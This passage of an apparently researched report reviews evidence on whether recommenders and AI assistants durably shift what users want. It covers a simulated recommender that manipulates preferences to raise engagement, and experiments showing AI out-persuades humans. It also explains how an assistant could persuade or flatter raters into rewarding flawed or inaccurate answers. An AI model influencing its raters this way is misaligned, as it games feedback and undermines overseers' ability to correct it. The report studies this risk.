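Almost all of these results come from asking people questions. This limitation matters less for understanding training, because training also uses people's ratings. An experiment showing that people rate sycophantic answers higher therefore measures the incentive fairly directly. The main doubt is whether paid participants using a seven-point scale rate answers the same way as ordinary users pressing a button.

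Self-reports are much weaker evidence of harm. People who say they won't apologize may later do so, and nobody checked whether Cheng's participants repaired their relationships. The messages they wrote are closer to real behaviour but were addressed to people in imagined disputes. The drop in social satisfaction in the three-week trial could mean that people's relationships got worse, or that they had started to judge the same relationships by a higher standard. Ibrahim and colleagues favour the second interpretation because people did not report spending less time with others.

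Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the month, participants could take extra time to say goodbye to their AI, and 44% chose to. This group had reported much more sadness about conversations ending than the rest (an average of 65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9), so the self-reports do seem to be linked to behaviour. Users of the warmer versions reported more of this sadness than users of the colder ones, but they were not significantly more likely to say goodbye, partly because many users of the coldest version did so too. Someone relying only on the questionnaire would have overestimated how consistently warmth affects behaviour.

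The same trial gives the best evidence here of a preference shift, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. After a month, people who had used a warmer version scored about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale of interest in seeking AI companionship in future than those who had used a colder one. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The extra interest came with no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

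In the dispute over GPT-4o, it was unclear whether the model had made its users want a warm assistant or had attracted people who already did. Random assignment rules out the second explanation in the trial, although the effect, a gap of 6 points, is far weaker than the devotion some GPT-4o users expressed. The trial also complicates OpenAI's plan to rely on longer-term measures. Warmth would look less attractive if a developer averaged engagement ratings over a month than it did on the first day, but it could look more attractive if the developer measured whether people wanted to come back, because people's wish for AI companionship grew even as their enjoyment faded.

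## Do recommender algorithms durably change what users want?

Kirk and colleagues could show that warmer chatbots increased people's interest in AI companionship because they assigned the chatbots at random and asked everyone the same questions a month later. Researchers who study recommender systems often have only records of what people clicked or watched, which can change a great deal while people's tastes stay the same.

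### What a change in clicks can mean

Suppose someone mostly clicked on sports videos in January and mostly clicks on cooking videos in June. At least four explanations fit.

| Explanation | What changed | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed wants | The person likes cooking videos more than they used to | Offer the same mixed menu to similar people who had different recommenders |
| Changed exposure | The feed contains more cooking videos | Compare how often the person clicks on each kind of video when it appears |
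| Better knowledge | The system found out that the person already liked cooking, or the person did | Measure people's tastes before the system adapts to them |
| Changed habits | The person now opens the app while making dinner | See whether the behaviour survives a break in the routine |

Exposure can greatly change what a person clicks on, even if their tastes stay the same. Suppose a person always clicks on 30% of the cooking videos they see and 10% of the sports videos. A feed of 20 cooking videos and 80 sports videos gets 6 clicks on cooking and 8 on sports. If the recommender reverses the mix, cooking gets 24 clicks and sports gets 2, so cooking's share of clicks rises from 43% to 92%.

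Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that when an algorithm keeps learning from its users, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about them or they have changed. Behaviour can shape preferences as well as reveal them, so someone who starts watching cooking videos only because they fill the feed may come to like them.

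An experiment at Netflix shows how much might be explained by better knowledge. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studied 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept a frozen version of the recommender, while the other received every improvement Netflix released. The improvements raised viewing time by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. They also shifted plays from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones.

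The researchers, who all worked at Netflix, explain this with a model in which each person's tastes are fixed. When a recommender has too little data to tell whether someone would enjoy a less famous film, it recommends a hit instead. A better algorithm needs less data, so it can recommend the less famous film to the people who would like it.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not have revealed a change in tastes, because the two groups chose from different recommendations throughout. Netflix could test for a change in tastes by giving both groups the same recommender afterwards and checking whether their choices still differed. Evidence on the variety of what people consume has the same limitation and is also inconsistent. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that recommenders can lead each person to explore more while concentrating total demand on fewer products,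 since everyone may be exploring the same ones.

### A simulation in which changing preferences pays

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender that could increase engagement by changing its users' preferences. Each user's preferences and each item are represented as directions on a circle. Users find an item more engaging the closer its direction is to theirs. All users start at around 130 degrees.

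The users adapt their preferences to what they expect to see. At each step they weigh their current preferences against others that would be easier to satisfy, much as someone in a town with only one kind of restaurant might come to like its food. They base their expectations on what the recommender has shown them, so it can steer their preferences.

The recommender gains from steering because users are more predictable in some parts of the circle than in others. If two items are equally common in the feed, and one matches the user's preferences perfectly while the other is unrelated to them, the user picks the matching one with probability

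exp(β) / (1 + exp(β)),

where β measures how consistently the user chooses. It has local peaks of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees. With β = 1, the user picks the matching item 73% of the time, and with β = 4, 98% of the time. A recommender can get more engagement from consistent users, so it benefits if people's preferences move to where they choose more consistently.

The team trained one recommender to maximize engagement at the next step and another to maximize it over the long run. The long-run recommender moved users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one small region. The next-step recommender did the same to a lesser degree.

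To discourage this, Carroll and colleagues propose penalizing changes in preferences that take people far from *safe shifts*, which are changes that designers have some reason to trust. They treat these distant changes as suspect, so they don't have to list every harmful one. Their experiments use two standards for what is safe: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They call the second "natural" shifts, and use them to roughly approximate how preferences would change without a recommender.

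The penalty compares how engaging each item the user picked is to them now with how engaging it would have been without the recommender's influence. If an item is worth 8 to the changed user but would have been worth only 1 to the uninfluenced user, the gap of 7 counts as a sign of influence. In training, the recommender's score is the sum of an item's value under the user's current, initial and natural preferences, weighted equally. The recommender can still earn points by pleasing a changed user, but it loses more if the original user would have disliked the item.

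| Recommender | Engagement judged by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations had negative value by both of the other standards. The penalty reduced its engagement by about 30% and made its recommendations much better when judged by its users' original preferences.

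A real operator can't observe preferences directly, so the team trained a second model on the simulated users' past choices, used it to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender, and trained the recommender against those predictions. The penalty still raised the sum of the three scores, judged by the users' true preferences, from about 3.4 to 15.5. But the predictive model's estimate for the unpenalized recommender was 7.2. An operator relying on that model would have ranked the two recommenders correctly but underestimated how bad the worse one was.

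The simulation shows that the incentive can work as theory predicts and that a penalty can counter it. It doesn't show how often this happens on real platforms, because Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which changing preferences would be rewarded. They also say nobody had yet measured how much real recommenders manipulate users.

### When people want their tastes to change

Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning behind this penalty promising but object to using random recommendations as the standard for how preferences would change naturally. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out. The penalty would discourage a recommender from helping this person gradually learn to enjoy mushroom dishes, because that would move them away from their initial preferences and probably also from those they would have developed with random recommendations.

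They argue that designers need to know people's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a television programme and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and wish they liked it. Clicks on the programme would look the same whether or not the viewer was happy to enjoy it. People also care about how their preferences change. Most approve of developing a taste through their own learning and experience, but may object if a company causes the same change without their permission.

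One proposal is to ask users for consent. If a recommender could predict how an item would affect a user's preferences, it could notify the user beforehand, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone who watched a few musicals from the 1970s could then say whether they want more of them or were only curious.

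Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might get around this by changing people's meta-preferences too. They leave open how easy that would be, but note that meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch, but it is unlikely to change whether they want to be healthy. Asking people before they start using a system would also help, because the system could not yet have influenced their answers. But those answers would go out of date, and a system that kept relying on them could hold people to old ambitions, as in the earlier example of Derek the would-be poet.

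A measured shift in preferences is therefore not enough to show that correction has failed. Researchers would also have to find out, ideally before the change happened, whether people wanted it.

### Feed experiments that found little effect on attitudes

Most large field experiments have measured political attitudes, which are easier to survey than tastes in videos. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced how much they used the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

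In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite change by making recommendations more one-sided. They built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and ran four experiments on two political issues with nearly 9,000 people. Some participants chose from ideologically balanced recommendations, while others got slanted ones that imitated a "filter bubble" or a "rabbit hole". Across more than 130,000 altered recommendations, the slant had no detectable polarizing effect in the short term.

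Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who claim that algorithms polarize people. This seems fair for the popular claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalize users in large numbers. But Liu and colleagues can't rule out slow changes from long exposure or effects on small, vulnerable groups, and they acknowledge that academic experiments can only detect effects above a certain size.

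The Meta experiment is limited in a different way because its participants were already using the algorithmic feed. If the feed had changed their views, it had done so before the experiment began, and removing the algorithm would reveal the change only if their views moved back within the study period.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues could test both directions because X let users choose between two feeds in 2023. One was a chronological list of posts from accounts they followed. The other was an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts, hid some, and added posts from other accounts. Of the participants, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one.

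The researchers worked without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. The table compares people who had to switch feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on (1,206 people) | Switching it off (3,759 people) |
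|---|---|---|
| Index of views on policy and current events (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 standard deviations |
| Share of policy priorities that Republicans emphasize | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
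| Follows any conservative account (2,387 people in total) | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. A change of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile, a modest effect for one person but one that could matter across millions of users. Party identification and hostility between the parties did not change, although Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment in which reordering posts in X's feed did affect that hostility.

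Sample size probably doesn't explain the missing effect in the second group, which was three times as large as the first. The reported p-value for the index (0.45) implies a margin of error of about 0.04 standard deviations. If switching the algorithm off had undone a shift of 0.12, the experiment should have detected it.

#### Why followed accounts matter

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow are part of the explanation. They compared both feeds for the same users and found that the algorithm made posts from conservatives about 20% more likely to appear, posts from political activists 27% more likely, and posts from news organizations 58% less likely. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more accounts of conservative activists.

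These choices would have affected what they saw even if they had gone back to the chronological feed. The researchers reconstructed what that feed would have contained and found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it, so it still influenced whose posts appeared in their chronological feed.

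The same process could explain the result at Meta. It also fits a 2018 experiment in which people deactivated Facebook, which cut them off from the accounts they followed as well as from the algorithm. Deactivation did reduce political polarization.

This explanation leaves open whether the algorithm changed what people wanted. Someone who starts following an activist may have acquired a new taste, or may have discovered an account they would always have liked. Any change in their opinions may also last only as long as they keep seeing the account's posts. In that case the lasting change is in what they see, and unfollowing a few accounts might reverse it.

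#### What the asymmetry leaves open

The difference between the two groups suggests that the algorithm's effects persist, but the experiment was too short to observe this. The people whose views shifted were still using the algorithmic feed at the final survey, so nobody measured their views after switching it off. The evidence that switching it off makes no difference comes from other people, who had used the algorithm for an unknown length of time.

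Those other people may also respond differently. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated on average, and used X more for serious news. The asymmetry remained when the team weighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But people who turn an algorithm off may differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they want to control what they see. A follow-up experiment could switch the algorithm on for a group of chronological users, switch it off again for a random half, and survey everyone months later.

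### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night use by recruiting 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers, in a friendly way, that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) found that the campaign increased late-night use.

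The platform ranks videos by a personalized score. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the scores of the sleep reminders for a random 10% of users, and stopped for each user once one had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the week of the campaign, about 18% of the first group and 2% of the second received a reminder.

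Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the bonus, and total use was 2.18% higher. After the campaign ended, total use stayed roughly 1% higher for six weeks before the effect became too small to detect. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

The researchers think the reminders revealed demand that already existed. They suggest that before the campaign, the recommender underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it got little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign made it show them these videos. Some people responded by watching more, and the recommender learned from this and gave them more of the content they liked after the bonus ended.

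Several results support this account. The mix of recommendations changed and stayed that way for eight weeks. The categories that gained most were generally those that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content in users' feeds before the campaign. Live streams, which the campaign's change to the ranking did not affect, gained no viewing time. If the reminders had simply made people like the platform more, those people might also have watched more live streams.

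But other results fit less well. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% in the eight weeks after the campaign, while the share for games rose by 3.9%. The researchers expected the recommender to learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates were consistent with this, but the differences between groups were too small to distinguish from chance. Users also became more likely to watch what the recommender showed them in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching within categories, but concede they can't fully rule out a general increase in people's willingness to engage.

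The effect is also surprisingly large for a single clip of less than thirty seconds, so the finding needs replication. If the reminders caused the whole increase, they nearly doubled late-night use among people who saw one because of the bonus. The researchers inferred from the recommender's later recommendations that it had retrained on the responses, but they did not observe its internal updates.

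Changed habits could explain part of the result. Luo and colleagues reject habit as the main cause because it would not change recommendations across 38 categories. But users could have got used to staying up late while the recommender also changed their feeds. Late-night use remained higher after the effect on total use had faded, which would happen if some people had moved their viewing to later hours. However, a small effect on total use may have remained but been too hard to detect.

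If the researchers are right, the campaign increased late-night viewing because the system learned more about what users wanted, not because their wants changed. The case is still a warning about correction. The platform was trying to reduce late-night viewing, but its campaign produced new data for a system that it ran to maximize use. That was enough to increase viewing without anyone manipulating users.

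### Tastes in films, television and music

Experiments on consumer tastes come closer to measuring wants directly. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports one on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers randomly divided the 750 films that the system rated most suitable into three groups. Over six months, the site recommended films from one group, asked users what they expected of films from another without recommending them, and did neither for the third.

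People watched about 1.2% of the films that the site neither asked about nor recommended, 1.4% of those it only asked about, and 3.0% of those it recommended. Drawing attention to a film therefore accounted for only a small part of the increase. When people were unsure about a film, a recommendation moved their expectations closer to the system's prediction. It also made them more likely to look up the details. They were learning about films they might enjoy, and the results contain no evidence that they came to enjoy different kinds of film.

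Recommendations can influence how much people say they liked something after seeing it. In the laboratory experiments in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), viewers saw a system's predicted rating for a television programme, watched the programme, and then rated it. When researchers altered some of the predictions, viewers' ratings moved in the same direction, in proportion to the alteration. The effect depended on how reliable viewers believed the system to be, so the number alone did not cause it.

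This matters for correction because recommenders learn from such ratings. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme 3 stars but sees that the system predicted 4 and gives it 3.3. The system then records an error of 0.7 when its real error was 1. It will correct itself too little, and its developers will think it is more accurate than it is.

*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* reports similar experiments with digital songs, in which randomly assigned recommendations changed how much people would pay. This happened even when people had to listen to the song before naming a price, so they were not just using the recommendation to guess what it sounded like. According to the Carlson School's faculty profile *Shawn Curley*, people would pay 10–15% more for each additional star on a five-star scale.

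These experiments measured people's judgments straight after a recommendation, so they provide little evidence about durable tastes. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen make a similar point about earlier research. Those studies had shown that people try unfamiliar music in a single session, but new tastes often take longer to form.

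The best evidence of a slower change in taste comes from *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro and Gómez, 2022), in which 110 people from Southern Europe received daily recommendations of electronic music for 12 weeks. Most participants had not known the genre well or particularly liked it. Varied recommendations made them more open to listening to it and weakened some of the stereotypes they associated with it. Many people would welcome a change like this. However, the sample was small and the researchers chose the music for its variety, so the result doesn't show how a recommender designed to keep people listening would affect their tastes.

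### Do preferences shift because the shift pays?

There is reasonable evidence that recommendations can change some attitudes and judgments, and weaker evidence that they change tastes over weeks or months. None of these field experiments shows whether recommenders influence people *because* doing so raises the recommenders' scores.

On X, the algorithmic feed made people both more engaged and more conservative. It could have caused each effect separately, rather than making people use X more by changing their views. The posts it showed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so it may have promoted conservative activists simply because their posts got strong reactions. Gauthier and colleagues also note that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, which would be a different cause.

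Netflix trains its recommender on signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, which it treats as proxies for whether members will stay subscribed long term. According to the theory about time horizons, an objective like this could reward changing people's tastes. But matching recommendations more closely to members' existing tastes also helps keep them subscribed, and seems easier.

Which remedy would work depends on why the shifts happen. If a recommender shifts preferences because its training objective rewards doing so, stronger optimization should produce larger shifts, and removing the incentive should reduce them. If the shifts are a side effect of showing people popular or provocative posts, they would remain even without that incentive. Operators would then have to measure the effects on users and limit them directly, as the safe-shifts penalty is meant to do.

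A platform could test this by training two recommenders on the same data, one to maximize immediate engagement and the other to maximize engagement over several months, and randomly assigning users to each. Some months later, it would offer both groups the same random selection of videos. If the second group's tastes had shifted more than the first's, and towards the kinds of video that keep people watching longest, the long-term incentive would be the likely cause. Netflix already keeps some subscribers on an old recommender for two months at a time, so a company of its size could run such a test.

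## How large and lasting is AI persuasion?

Unlike a recommender system, which can only choose what to show people, an AI assistant can argue with them. If it can talk users and raters out of their objections, they may approve of bad answers even though their tastes haven't changed.

### The argument that persuasion is too weak

The effects of AI persuasion may be limited, because a single conversation shifts most people's views on a political question only modestly, the effect fades, and few people outside an experiment would sit through a long argument with a chatbot. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI systems are extremely persuasive in studies. But Tadepalli argues that their influence should be visible in the world, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use them, and finds no evidence of it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade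 professionals in lab settings*, also thinks the results probably don't carry over outside the lab.

Applied to feedback, the argument is that an assistant may sometimes persuade the people correcting it, but they soon return to their own judgment and correct it. Whether this happens depends on how much a conversation changes their views, how long the change lasts, and when they give feedback.

### How far one conversation moves people

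The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The team recruited 76,977 British adults for conversations with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Each model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A typical version of the AI moved people 9.4 points further than a control group, and 15.2 points if they had disagreed at first.

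Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Giving the models information about participants, such as their age, politics and reasons for their views, added only 0.43 points, although many people had expected AI to persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person.

Training a model specifically to persuade could matter even more. The team trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change the participant's mind, and the chatbot then sent the best of at least 12 candidates. This added 2.3 points for open models. One small model went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. This method creates an influence incentive in its simplest form, because it scores replies only on how much they are predicted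 to change the person's mind.

Developers' ordinary training can also make a model more persuasive. The 27 March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Going by its date, the March version is probably the one OpenAI restored after the April rollback. The comparison doesn't show which part of OpenAI's training was responsible.

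Other studies found smaller effects. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports an experiment in which chatbots moved more than 2,000 Americans by a couple of points towards Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, which is still a larger effect than a typical campaign advertisement has. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, the effects were 2.5 to 4 points. People may have firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies.

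*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a partly overlapping team, compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

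| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than AI. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked with AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked with a canvasser.

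So the first part of the reassuring argument is doubtful. A shift of 13 points is more than the best human persuaders in these experiments achieved, and it could easily reverse a close comparison between two answers.

### Why more claims persuade more

AI's advantage seems to come mainly from *claim density*, the number of checkable factual claims it makes in a conversation. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

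That restriction also made the messages shorter and slower, so it doesn't isolate the effect of claims. The 2025 experiments provide separate evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence made the most claims and changed the most minds. They were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive, while models told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than those given the simple instruction. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

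It could be good news that evidence persuades people, but only if the evidence is true. About 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Selecting the most persuasive replies also made open models slightly less accurate. False claims did not seem to persuade better than true ones, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. Accuracy more likely fell because a model producing as many claims as possible runs out of true ones.

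Participants in the 2026 experiments could barely tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. In training, a rater who rewards informative answers may therefore reward a longer list of claims whether or not they are true.

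In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that experience with an unreliable assistant made students trust it less only when they learned the correct answers. Students discussed four reasoning questions with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong, then discussed a fifth on which it disagreed with them. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, 95% of the students with the reliable assistant adopted its view on the last question, compared with 61% of those with the unreliable one. When the researchers did not reveal the answers, the figures were 90% and 89%.

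Students had felt very unsure about the last question, so these percentages are higher than they would be for most questions. Still, this situation resembles that of a paid rater who judges many answers from one model and rarely learns which were correct. Of the tactics Jones and colleagues looked for across all their experiments, flattery was most closely associated with success.

### How quickly the effect fades

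There is much better evidence that persuasion fades. A month after the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained among participants who had talked with GPT-4o. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, about a third of the effect on voters' choice of candidate remained after a month. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat made people feel almost 10 points warmer towards the other party's supporters, but most of this increase disappeared within a week.

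In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, a median of ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3), and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The larger donations had not lasted either. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, AI had no detectable effect on donations. The team had not registered this follow-up in advance, but people who had talked with AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with humans.

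Some effects last at least two weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a dialogue with an AI increased people's intellectual humility, and the increase was the same size 14 days later. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), chatbots argued for different moral principles. People's shift towards judging acts by their consequences held steady for two weeks, while their shift towards following moral rules partly faded. A smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), also found an effect after two weeks.

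The difference may arise because news and friends keep reminding people of the arguments for their old political views, whereas few people hear daily arguments about intellectual humility. If so, political experiments may overstate how quickly the influence of an assistant's account of its own work would fade, because usually nobody else is arguing that the work was poor. No study has tested this.

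### Ratings come before the effect fades

Even if persuasion fades quickly, that does little to protect feedback given right away. Users and paid raters usually judge an answer soon after reading it, when the assistant's influence is strongest.

Suppose a sound answer deserves 70 points out of 100 and a flawed one deserves 62. The assistant defends the flawed answer well enough to raise the user's rating of it by 13 points, about as much as AI moved political attitudes. If asked immediately, the user would rate the flawed answer 75 and the sound one 70. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, the user would rate the flawed answer about 67, below the sound one.

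By the time the user has mostly recovered from the assistant's influence, the developers may already have trained on the first rating. That training makes answers like the flawed one more common, and the change doesn't fade by itself. New users will then meet the more persuasive assistant and rate it when its influence on them is strongest.

The fading of persuasion therefore helps more when people judge a system later, such as an auditor reviewing it months after using it or a regulator taking a year to decide. It also helps with delayed ratings, if developers collect them. But much current training and testing relies on quick reactions, including the A/B test that favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o.

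### What happens when conversations repeat

People use assistants again and again, so a new conversation may come before the effect of the last one has gone. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each has an effect E, 40% of the accumulated effect carries over to the next month, and the effects simply add up. The effect just after the second conversation is 1.4E, and after the third it is 1.56E. The peak approaches

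E (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = E / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67E.

Just before each new conversation, the effect is down to about 0.67E. If E is 10 points, the person's opinion would eventually swing between about 7 and 17 points above where it started. Monthly persuasion would permanently maintain about two thirds of the effect of a single conversation, but the peak would not grow much after the third.

More frequent conversations leave less time for the effect to fade between them. At the same rate of decay, four evenly spaced conversations a month would give a peak effect of about 4.9E, and daily conversations about 33E. If E were 10 points, the daily figure would be 330 points on a 100-point scale, so the effects can't keep adding up.

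One reason is that people who already agree have less room to move. Suppose someone starts at 50 points and each conversation instead closes a fifth of their remaining distance to full agreement. The first conversation still moves them 10 points, but with monthly conversations and the same 40% carried over, the effect peaks at 14.7 points rather than 16.7. Repetition might also become less effective if the assistant has already used its best arguments or the user gets tired of them.

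The actual pattern of decay could push the total the other way. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found 14% of the effect remaining, whereas a steady loss of 60% a month would leave only 1% after five months and practically nothing after ten. They tested different models and issues from the 2025 experiments, but the two results together suggest that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

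That small part could matter over many conversations. Suppose 15% of each effect never fades, while the rest fades fast enough that 40% of the total is left after a month. If the effects simply add up, the peak after twelve monthly conversations would be about 3E and still rising. Nobody knows whether the lasting part adds up like this, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

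The best direct evidence, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), favours the reassuring argument. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

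Eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to talk about politics.

This counts strongly against the idea that small nudges accumulate into large changes of opinion, but it is less reassuring about feedback on assistants. Most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the quiet persuader may have had few chances to influence them. An assistant that tries to make its own work look good has a chance in every conversation, because users are always asking it to do something. The open conversation also came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect probably had less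 time to fade.

A new dataset, *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), may help researchers study the effects of repeated conversations with AI. It covers 770 Italian adults who each discussed one subject with one model once a week for four weeks. However, it records how much people thought they had changed their minds, and has no comparison group that talked about something unrelated.

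### Changing opinions and changing actions

Most of these studies measure people's opinions, but giving a rating is an action. Opinions and actions can respond to different kinds of persuasion, as Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, which reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants discussed a real petition with an AI and could then sign it with their name and email address. The conversation made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

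The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 set-ups in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies, including appeals to emotion and help with making a specific plan, had an effect of 23.7 points on signatures.

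These correlations are imprecise. With only 15 set-ups, the first result is compatible with a true correlation of around 0.5. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict. But attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

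If ratings work like petition signatures, how far AI moves people's opinions doesn't predict how far it moves their ratings. An assistant might raise its share of thumbs-up without changing anyone's opinion of its answers, just by getting more satisfied users to press the button. Pressing a button also takes less effort than signing a petition. The sycophancy experiments are more useful here because they measured ratings directly.

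### Trained evaluators and daily users

Nearly all the people in these studies were paid online participants or students, and the researchers usually chose the subject and told the AI to persuade. Trained evaluators should be harder to persuade. They may know the subject, and Jones and colleagues found that people who were more confident in their first answer were persuaded less. Their employers can also warn them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short notice saying that developers and users can instruct AI to persuade and that it may present information selectively. The notice reduced the AI's effect on attitudes by about 48%, without noticeably reducing people's general trust in AI.

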